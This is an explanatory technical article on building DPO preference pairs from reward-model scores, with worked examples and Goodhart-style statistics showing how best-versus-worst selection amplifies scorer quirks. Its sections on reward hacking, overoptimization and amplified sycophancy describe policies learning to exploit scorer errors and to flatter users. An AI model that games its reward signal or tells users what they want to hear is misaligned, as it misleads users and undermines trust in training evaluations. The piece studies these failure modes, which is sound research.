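# Best-versus-worst response selection and reward-model bias in preference pairs

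## How a reward model turns sampled responses into preference pairs

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when it can already answer questions and follow instructions. Developers use comparisons between responses to push the model towards better ones. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Because human judgments are expensive at scale, many developers sample several responses to a prompt and have a second model, called a reward model, score each one. They commonly pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the choice of pair affects how many of those mistakes end up in the training data.

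### Scores and what they mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to be higher for responses that people would prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build one. They start from a language model that already follows instructions, add a layer on top that outputs one number, and fit the result to human comparisons.

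The fitting needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

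where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. With $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the human comparisons, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

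The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change its output. A score of 3 may therefore mean different things on different prompts. The score gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, avoids this problem because any constant added to both scores cancels.

Many pipelines don't use a Bradley-Terry reward model. Some ask a general-purpose language model to grade each response from 1 to 10. Others use PairRM, a ranking model that compares responses two at a time and appears in several of the pairing experiments. We use "scorer" for all of these models. A gap of 2 between Bradley-Terry scores corresponds to specific odds that one response is preferred to the other, but a gap of 2 on a ten-point scale can't be interpreted that way, so a cut-off that suits one scorer may make no sense for another.

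### What DPO takes as input

The older way to use a reward model was reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the expected score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs directly and skips that loop. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big], \quad \text{with } h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

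The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how closely the policy has to stay to the reference. The log-ratio $h_\theta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The implicit reward gap is the chosen response's $h_\theta$ minus the rejected response's. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio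 in place of the score.

DPO trains on triples of text (prompt, chosen response, rejected response) and does not use the reward model's scores $r$. At the first training step the policy and the reference are identical, so the implicit reward gap is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair, whether the reward model scored the two responses a hundredth of a point apart or ten points apart. The gradient also weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{implicit reward gap})$, which depends only on the policy. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns the right order.

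In plain DPO, the reward model's scores affect training only by determining which responses are paired and which of the two is preferred. Developers can change this by altering the loss. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, describes a loss that weights each response in a pair by the reward model's estimate of the probability that it is the better one. A near-tie therefore counts for less than a clear win, whereas the original loss counts both as full wins.

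### From prompt to pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, set out the pipeline that has become popular for making preference data without human annotators:

1. Take a prompt from a collection.
2. Sample $N$ responses from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the scorer on each response.
4. Select two responses and mark the higher-scored one as chosen.
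5. Repeat for all prompts, then train the policy on the pairs with DPO.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), whose paper *SimPO* introduces a variant of DPO without a reference model, sample from the policy itself to reduce the mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the policy would write. Other datasets pair responses from different models, so the pairs also reflect differences between the models. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, drew one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct for each prompt and used a reward model to choose between them. Roughly 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma and 70% of the rejected ones from Mistral, so a policy trained on such data learns partly to write like one model and unlike another. When all $N$ responses come from one model, the differences within a pair come only from that model's own variation and from step 4.

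Several rules exist for step 4:

- Best-versus-worst pairing takes the highest-scored response as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. No other pair from the same sample has a larger score gap.
- Best-versus-random pairing also takes the highest-scored response as chosen, but draws the rejected one at random from the remaining $N-1$.
- Random pairing draws two responses at random and lets the scorer say which is chosen. The top response may not appear at all.
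- Gap filtering works on pairs that another rule has produced, and keeps only those whose score gap lies above, below or between set limits. It can remove a prompt altogether, for instance when all the responses score about the same and the filter demands a large gap.
- Selection by position uses the distribution of scores for the prompt. Xiao and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then take the responses nearest to seven landmarks: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations to either side of it. Seven landmarks give 21 possible pairs.

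Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, formally define best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairing and note that $N = 2$ is the ordinary comparison of two responses. Two samples form only one possible pair, so the first three rules all choose it, but they can choose different pairs when $N$ is larger.

### One prompt, five responses

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk is firm?" The policy writes five responses, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores them. The responses and scores are invented.

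| Response | Content | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right time (ten to twelve minutes), in a guide with headings and bullet points | 210 | 3.5 |
| B | Right time, plus a sentence about cooling the egg | 35 | 2.5 |
| C | Right time and nothing else | 6 | 1.5 |
| D | Wrong time (six minutes, which leaves the yolk soft), in a friendly short paragraph | 40 | −0.5 |
| E | Opens with remarks on eggs in general and breaks off before giving a time | 30 | −2.0 |

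The mean score is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 2.0. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and the rules pick among them as follows.

| Rule | Pair (chosen over rejected) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst | A over E | 5.5 |
| Best-versus-random | A over B, C, D or E, each with probability 1/4 | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 or 5.5; average 3.1 |
| Random pairing | Any of the ten pairs, each with probability 1/10 | 1.0 to 5.5; average 2.8 |
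| Random pairing, keeping only gaps above 4 | A over E, or B over E | 5.5 or 4.5 |
| Random pairing, keeping only gaps from 2 to 4 | A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D, or C over E | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Maximum against one standard deviation below the mean | A over D | 4.0 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer A to E with probability 99.6%, and A to B with probability 73%. If the scorer is roughly right, best-versus-worst pairing is therefore very likely to put the pair in the correct order. But A is correct, complete, long and heavily formatted, while E is none of these, and the DPO loss doesn't indicate which of these differences the policy should learn. B and D are about equally long and equally plain, and differ mainly in the cooking time.

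Selection by position needs more than five responses per prompt. Among five numbers, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean (with the standard deviation computed by dividing by five), so the response nearest to two standard deviations below the mean is always the lowest-scored one. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt to compare positions. With that many, the lowest-scored response is usually rarer and stranger than the one nearest to two standard deviations below the mean.

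### Where the rules came from

Best-versus-random pairing became familiar through Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with responses from four models that GPT-4 had rated on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They took the response with the highest mean rating as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than taking the lowest-rated response, because they wanted more diversity and a harder task for DPO. The resulting dataset, binarized UltraFeedback, is still used. The experiments in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) use its 61,100 training pairs.

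Several projects have used best-versus-worst pairing. Snorkel AI had Mistral-7B-Instruct write five responses to each prompt, ranked them with PairRM, and ran DPO on the top and bottom ones, repeating the cycle three times. *West-of-N* (2024) used the best and worst of $N$ responses to train reward models instead of policies. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method, one model both writes and grades the responses. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that this method also paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored for DPO.

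Other researchers copied the version in *SimPO*. Meng and colleagues followed Snorkel AI's recipe but made a single pass. They sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with PairRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They later switched to ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and reported much better results. They also encouraged others to adopt their training set-ups so that comparisons would be fair. Huang and Goyal adopted the five-sample procedure, and by 2025 Xiao and colleagues were calling best-versus-worst selection conventional practice.

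Best-versus-worst selection remains in use, usually with extra conditions. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it for two Japanese models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They sampled four responses per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, grade each for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The response with the highest grade became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Because integer grades produce ties, they allowed up to two rejected responses when several shared the lowest grade. They then kept a prompt only if its highest grade was above 6 and at least 2 points above the lowest. For safety prompts, which were graded from 1 to 5, the highest grade had to be above 3 and at least 1 point above the lowest. Finally, they removed any pair in which one response was more than one and a half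 times as long as the other, to limit length bias.

That is best-versus-worst pairing with a gap filter and a length limit. In the egg example, the length limit would remove the pair with A chosen over E, since A is seven times as long. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a similar method, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and excludes ties and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. Developers who select extremes evidently expect length differences to accompany score differences, and they take precautions against that one feature.

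Recent work also uses random pairing. For the Ministral 3 models, Mistral sampled two responses at a time from the policy during training and ranked them with its reward model, rather than selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a larger sample.

Pairing the best response with the worst is attractive because a wide score gap makes the order of the pair more trustworthy, and DPO depends entirely on that order. But *West-of-N* cautioned early on that taking the best and worst of a large $N$ could "hack" the scorer, that is, select responses because of the scorer's errors instead of their quality. Nearly all the experiments that can test this come from open models of about 1 to 12 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. They bear on whether best-versus-worst pairing, or a filter that keeps only large score gaps, puts more of the scorer's errors and irrelevant preferences into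 the data than random pairing or moderate gaps would, and whether the policy then learns them.

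## What a reward-model quirk is, and three meanings of amplifying it

In the egg example, the long formatted guide (A) scores one point more than the short plain answer (B), although both give the right cooking time. The extra point could have any of four origins:

- Random scoring error. The point is an accident of training, and a second reward model trained in the same way would not reproduce it.
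- A bias shared with human raters. People comparing responses may also favour long or tidy ones, and the reward model learned this from their choices.
- A quirk. This reward model gives extra points for headings and bullet points, although people and most other reward models would not.
- A real difference in quality. The guide contains useful details, and is longer and more formatted because of them.

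The scores alone don't show whether an error is random, a quirk of the scorer, or a bias the scorer shares with people. Retraining the scorer exposes random error, and comparing its judgments with those of other scorers and people exposes quirks. A shared bias is harder to catch because human checkers would approve the affected pairs. Finding it requires a standard other than preference, such as whether an answer is correct.

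A reward model's random error can be large. It is fixed once training ends, because the model normally gives the same response the same score every time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads (the final layers that output the score) shared one underlying model and the same training data, yet their scores for the same good response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of that spread may be constant offsets between heads, which cancel out in the gap between two scores from the same head.

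Language models used as graders also vary from run to run. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on whether a response met a criterion agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement fell to about 90% on criteria that only some responses to a prompt met, which determine how a grader ranks those responses.

### Comparing scorers with people

To separate style from quality, an experimenter can try to change only the style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both responses in a pair were rewritten text. Four open reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

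The reward models scored the padded version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human judges preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The bias toward jargon is clear only in comparison with the human rate, because 47.5% on its own looks like indifference. The reward models scored the version with list structure higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly agreed with them, so either people share the bias or the lists helped.

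Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time, so a slight imbalance in the data may have become a much stronger preference in the reward models' scores. However, all four reward models were trained on the same data collection, so their shared preferences may be specific to that data.

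The Bradley-Terry loss may be part of the problem. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Distance Distracts* that training updates grow larger with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. If the responses differ only by one faulty step in a proof, the update is weak even when the model ranks them wrongly. Reward models trained this way may learn broad differences better than small decisive ones.

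### Comparing scorers with each other

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The top-scoring words included "love", "wonder" and "hope" for the one built on Google's Gemma, and "freedom" and "opportunity" for the one built on Meta's Llama. The lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. They were slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based model.

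The same ten models then ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models but only 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Five models put "Unconditional love" first. ArmoRM, the scorer that Meng and colleagues adopted for their later pairs, put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, and another model chose "Sports bra". Agreement with people was also weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). If that carries over to full responses, a scorer is less trustworthy at the low end, where best-versus-worst pairing finds its rejected response. It may well not carry over, because these were one-phrase answers and the website's visitors were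 not a representative sample.

Reward models agree with each other more than with people, which suggests that they share many of their errors. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found one reason in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that size. A whole family of reward models can therefore share a quirk, and averaging several Llama-based ones would not remove what they inherited from Llama.

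Even a familiar bias, such as length bias, can run in opposite directions in different reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

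Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, swapped male, female and neutral pronouns in otherwise identical sentences. Reward models differed in which gender they scored higher, and across 24 models the size of the bias had almost no correlation with benchmark score (−0.09). Studying what a pairing rule does to a scorer's quirks therefore requires measuring that particular scorer's quirks, not relying on its benchmark score.

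### Three meanings of amplification

Suppose a response's score $s$ is the sum of its quality $q$ and an error $e$, which contains random error, shared bias and quirks. The score gap between two responses is then the difference in quality plus the difference in error, $\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$. "Best-versus-worst pairing amplifies the scorer's bias" can mean three things.

Amplification in the pairs means that an attribute is more imbalanced in best-versus-worst pairs than in random pairs. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the imbalance is the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has it, minus the share in which only the rejected response has it. One can test for amplification by building both datasets from the same sampled responses and comparing their imbalances.

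Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that helps here. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the feature and 0 if not, and let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than $y$. Taking the best of $N$ samples changes the frequency of the feature by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{N-1})$, where Cov is the covariance over the policy's responses. The same reasoning applied to the lowest-scoring sample gives the imbalance under best-versus-worst pairing (if scores never tie):

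$$\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)] - \mathbb{E}[g(y_l)] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{N-1} - (1-U)^{N-1}\big).$$

Random pairing is the case $N = 2$, where the result depends on whether the feature tends to go with higher scores across the whole range. With a large $N$, almost all the weight falls on the very highest and lowest scores.

Amplification in the score gap means that error makes up a larger share of the average gap, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta e]/\mathbb{E}[\Delta s]$ rises. Counting features can't establish this, because it requires a measure of quality independent of the scorer, such as verified answers or careful human ratings, expressed on the same scale as the scores.

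Amplification in the policy means that the trained model shows the feature more than it would with another pairing rule. The test is to train two policies, one with each rule, from the same starting point and on the same prompts and number of pairs, then count how often the feature appears in their responses to new prompts. A win rate is a poor substitute for this count because the judge may share the bias. The language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people favoured it in about 50%.

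The egg example shows how the first two meanings can differ. Suppose A's formatting earned it one undeserved point and every other score is accurate.

| Rule | Imbalance in formatting | Average score gap | Part of the gap due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 40% | 2.8 | 0.4 (14%) |
| Random pairing, keeping only gaps above 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 (10%) |
| Best-versus-worst | 100% | 5.5 | 1.0 (18%) |
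| Best-versus-random | 100% | 3.1 | 1.0 (32%) |

Keeping only large gaps increases the imbalance but reduces the share of error. Best-versus-random pairing has the same imbalance as best-versus-worst but a much larger share of error, mainly because it sometimes pairs A with B, where the undeserved point is the whole gap. These are invented numbers for one prompt, so they don't show which rule is worse in general, but they do show that amplification in the pairs doesn't imply amplification in the score gap. The reverse doesn't hold either, because random error can make up more of the gap without favouring any feature.

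Some evidence suggests that reward models are less reliable on close pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the correlation between reward-model scores and human ratings dropped significantly among responses that people had rated as similarly good. Random pairing produces more of these near-ties, which is one reason to prefer pairs with a wide gap in score.

Neither kind of amplification in the data guarantees amplification in the policy. For instance, a policy trained on A over E might mainly learn to finish its answers rather than to format them. Errors without a consistent direction may also largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. Conversely, a policy could show more of a feature without any extra imbalance in its data if wider contrasts moved it further from the reference model in the same number of steps.

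### Hard cases

If a policy puts headings in every response, a scorer that gives a point for headings gives every sample the same point. The point cancels in every score gap, so no pairing rule can amplify the quirk in the pairs. Shapira and colleagues make a similar argument about sycophancy. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses have a feature, the change from optimising against the reward scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the responses have it and about 0.02 when 98% do.

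The same cancellation applies to quirks that depend on the prompt. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three reward models scored identical responses differently depending on a description of the user, and the direction of the shift differed between models. All responses to a prompt come with the same description, so any shift that is equal for all of them cancels when they are compared. Selection acts on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a correlation between length and score across a whole dataset can mislead. Fein and colleagues measured correlations of 0.61 for the older reward model and 0.27 for a newer one across a benchmark's responses. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, on a different test set, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute size over the five models.

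Mixing responses from several models can make a hidden quirk reappear. Fein and colleagues found that reward-model scores correlate weakly with how typical a response is of a particular language model's style, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Responses sampled from a single policy probably differ much less in how typical they are of a given model's style.

A feature that helps on some prompts and hurts on others is harder to classify. For example, a response should agree with the user only when the user is right. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion. The five models still favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong, and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. They tried to remove the bias by deleting one direction from the model's internal representation, but could not reduce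 harmful agreement without costs such as losing some helpful agreement. A count of how often the chosen response agrees with the user would combine harmful and helpful agreement.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that some leading reward models scored stereotypes lower for race and religion but higher for gender and profession, so their overall bias was near zero. For features like these, imbalance means little without separate counts of the prompts where the feature helps and those where it hurts.

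The remaining case is a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text but badly wrong on rare, degenerate outputs. Christian and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search for high-scoring strings and found that the small Gemma-based model gave 9.7 points to an ungrammatical jumble of cheerful phrases, compared with about 4.6 for the best single words on a similar question. A policy would seldom write such a string, so a check on typical responses would miss the problem.

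Selecting responses by score can still make a rare quirk common among the chosen responses. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses are degenerate in a way that earns the top score. With random pairing, a degenerate response would be the chosen one for 2% of prompts. With best-versus-worst pairing, this would happen for 5% of prompts with five samples, 47% with 64 samples and 87% with 200. The scorer's average error is the same in every case.

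## How selecting extremes changes the mix of quality and error

Most scoring errors are smaller than those that give a degenerate response the top score. A simple statistical model shows what happens to these smaller errors when a developer keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring of $N$ responses.

As before, a response's score is its quality plus an error, $s = q + e$. Suppose that among the policy's responses to one prompt, $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The scores are then normal too, with variance $\sigma_s^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$. We can assume that $q$ and $e$ both have mean zero, because constants cancel in the score gap.

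### With normal errors, the error's share of the gap is the same for every N

Let $m(N)$ be the expected value of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for $N = 2$, 1.16 for $N = 5$ and 2.75 for $N = 200$. By symmetry the smallest draw averages $-m(N)$, so the average gap under best-versus-worst pairing is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s] = 2\,m(N)\,\sigma_s.$$

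That is 1.13 standard deviations of the score for two samples, 2.33 for five and 5.49 for 200.

To split the gap into quality and error, one needs the average quality of responses with a given score. For independent normal variables it is a fixed fraction of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \lambda s, \quad \text{with } \lambda = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

The pairing rule looks only at scores, so this holds for whichever responses it picks. Therefore

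$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q] = \lambda \cdot 2\,m(N)\,\sigma_s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta e] = (1-\lambda)\cdot 2\,m(N)\,\sigma_s.$$

Under this model, the quality and error parts of the score gap grow with $N$ by the same factor, so best-versus-worst pairing does not increase the error's share of the gap. That share is $1-\lambda$ for any $N$, or one half if quality and error vary equally. It is the same for best-versus-random pairing, whose average gap is $m(N) \cdot N/(N-1)$ standard deviations, and for any gap filter, because each point of score gap corresponds to $\lambda$ points of quality on average. The shares differed between rules in the egg example, but that was one prompt with one particular error.

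The formula for $\mathbb{E}[q \mid s]$ is a case of regression to the mean, so responses with extreme scores are usually less extreme in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula and describe selection as acting on quality and noise in proportion to their variances. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the effect regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

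Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone chooses the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, its true value falls short of its estimate on average. With three equally good options and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85, which is $m(3)$. Best-versus-worst pairing introduces this kind of error at both ends, because the chosen response's score is probably too high and the rejected response's score is probably too low.

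Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. This does little for preference pairs, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking, and therefore the pairs, unchanged. Shrinking would change the pairs only if the developer knew that some kinds of response get noisier scores and shrank those scores more.

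### A quirk still appears in more of the pairs as N grows

The imbalance in the features of the pairs can change with $N$ even when the share of error stays constant. Suppose a feature such as the amount of formatting raises a response's score but has nothing to do with quality, and that it is normally distributed across responses and has a correlation of 0.2 with the score. It explains 4% of the variance in scores, so by the same reasoning as before it accounts for 4% of the average score gap at every $N$.

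One formula gives both the chance that the better response is the chosen one and the chance that the chosen response has more of the feature. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of the score with quality, or with the feature, and let $R$ be the gap measured in standard deviations of the score. The probability that the chosen response has more of it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho R}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right),$$

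where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging over the possible gaps gives the figures below. For random pairs the average has an exact form, $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The other rows treat the distribution of $R$ as roughly normal, which puts them within about half a percentage point. The table assumes that quality and error have equal variances, so quality has a correlation of 0.71 with the score.

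| Rule | Average gap (standard deviations) | Better response is chosen | Chosen response has more of the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 1.13 | 75% | 56% |
| Best-versus-random, N = 5 | 1.45 | 80% | 58% |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 5 | 2.33 | 92% | 63% |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 20 | 3.73 | 99% | 70% |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 64 | 4.69 | 99.9% | 75% |
| Best-versus-worst, N = 200 | 5.49 | over 99.9% | 79% |

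Selecting extremes does, then, amplify the quirk in the pairs. Going from random pairs to the best and worst of five makes the order much more reliable and the quirk somewhat more consistent. Beyond about 20 samples, the order barely improves, but the quirk continues to rise, from 70% of pairs to 79%. The quirk has more room to rise because it correlates only weakly with the score, while anything strongly correlated with the score soon approaches 100% and levels off.

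The amplification is smaller for weaker quirks. Fein and colleagues measured correlations averaging 0.1 in size for length among responses to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, the values in the last column would be 53% for random pairs, 57% for the best and worst of five, and 65% for the best and worst of 200. For a yes-or-no feature that half the responses have, with a correlation of 0.2, the imbalance defined earlier would be about 11%, 23% and 51% for the same three kinds of pairs.

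Selection also makes the pairs favor useful minor features more consistently. If mentioning a safety precaution had a correlation of 0.2 with the score, for example, the preference for it would become more consistent across pairs. The same applies to every feature that the scorer rewards, good or bad.

The assumption of equal variances roughly fits how often reward models agree with people. The base model in *West-of-N* matched human judgments on 72.5% of held-out pairs of summaries, close to the 75% in the first row. If the reward model's error caused all of the disagreement, that error would make up 58% of the gap, but some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments.

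### Errors that are not normal

The constant share depends on the normal distribution, and the extremes are where a departure from it matters most.

When errors have a heavy tail, huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls as $1/t^3$, the largest of $N$ errors is of the order of $N^{1/3}$, which is about 1.7 for 5 samples, 5.8 for 200 and 21.5 for 10,000. The largest of $N$ standard normal values grows far more slowly, from 1.16 to 2.75 to 3.85. So if quality is normally distributed, with enough samples the top score goes to the response with the largest error in its favor.

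Suppose that error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass it returns to the average for all responses. In the same setting, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a negative correlation between score and quality among the top scores.

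These results concern the top of the distribution, but the same argument applies at the bottom if large negative errors are as common as large positive ones. Best-versus-worst pairing would then compare two responses of about average quality, and nearly the whole score gap would be error. The normal model rules out this amplification of error's share of the gap.

Bounded errors, by contrast, make up a smaller share of the gap as differences in quality grow, because errors no larger than $b$ in either direction can add at most $2b$ to it. Kwa and colleagues also prove, more generally, that stronger selection raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential.

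For many prompts, however, quality has an upper limit. An answer about boiling an egg can't be much better than right, clear and complete. Suppose half the responses are right and half wrong, with qualities of +1 and −1, and the scorer adds normal error with a standard deviation of 1. By numerical integration, error then makes up 48% of the score gap for random pairs, 50% for the best and worst of five, and 72% for the best and worst of 200. Its share grows because the quality gap can't exceed 2, while the score gap keeps widening as more responses are sampled. The labels still improve, since the chosen response is right about 91% of the time with five samples and over 99% with 200.

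*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives how the average quality of the top-scored response changes as the number of samples grows, assuming that quality is bounded and error is independent of it. With normal errors, this average approaches the maximum quality. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off between the maximum and the average for all responses. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average for all responses. In the paper's simulations with heavy-tailed errors (Student's $t$ distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), quality rose and then started falling before 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is close to normal, it had not started falling by then.

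Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tails of the two distributions. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal, and the score is exact except for responses of middling quality, which get normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the most extreme scores come from middling responses with large errors, so the quality of the selected response approaches the average as selection becomes more extreme. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if quality is bounded and normal errors vary most at one level of quality, the quality of the top-scored response approaches that level as the sample grows. If that level is low, the top-scored response in a large sample is worse than a random pick.

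A scorer may well have more variable errors on wrong answers, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this case. Suppose that correct answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With few samples, the top response is usually correct because of the higher mean. With many, the wrong answers win because their scores spread further. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

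$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula puts the crossover at 7 samples. This is only a first approximation. If half the answers are correct, the exact expected maximum scores of the two groups cross at around 54 samples. At 200 samples, the top-scoring answer is wrong more often than not.

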